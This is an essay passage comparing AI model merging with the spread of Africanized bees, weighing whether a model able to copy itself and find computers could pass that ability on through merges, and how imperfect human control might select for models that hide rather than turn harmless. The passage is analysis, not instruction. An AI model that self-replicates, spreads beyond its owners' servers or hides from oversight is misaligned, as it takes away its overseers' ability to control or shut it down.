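Boudry makes a similar point about the virus that causes COVID-19. When Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", he replied that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues answered that their point was instead that people knew how such diseases emerge and could have regulated those routes better.

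Merging could repeat the story of the bees only if one parent model, like the African queens, could spread on its own, by copying itself and finding computers to run on. A merge might then pass that ability to a more capable relative. The merging experiments tested refusals and skills such as mathematics and coding, so they don't show whether the ability to self-copy would survive averaging the models' weights.

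African and European bees could mate wherever they met, but a merge requires parent models with compatible weights and a person or program to carry it out. The merged model also needs hardware to run on. A model with seven billion weights runs on a good home computer, but one as large as DeepSeek-R1T Chimera needs a server with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, and the server's owner can turn it off.

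In other ways merging is more powerful than mating. A merge can have a dozen parents, while a bee has at most two. Sexual reproduction breaks up a successful combination of genes in the next generation, but people can make any number of exact copies of a successful merge. They can also restore an old version from a disk years after the last copy stopped running. But exact copying also helps anyone trying to keep control, because identical files are easy to recognise and a fault found in one copy is present in all of them.

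The bees' later history complicates the claim that imperfect control breeds resistance. Africanized bees arrived in Puerto Rico in the 1990s and became much gentler within a couple of decades, although they still lived wild. Biologists have suggested that people on the crowded island contributed by destroying the most aggressive colonies and leaving the others alone. This control was far from complete, but colonies could survive it by being harmless as well as by hiding.
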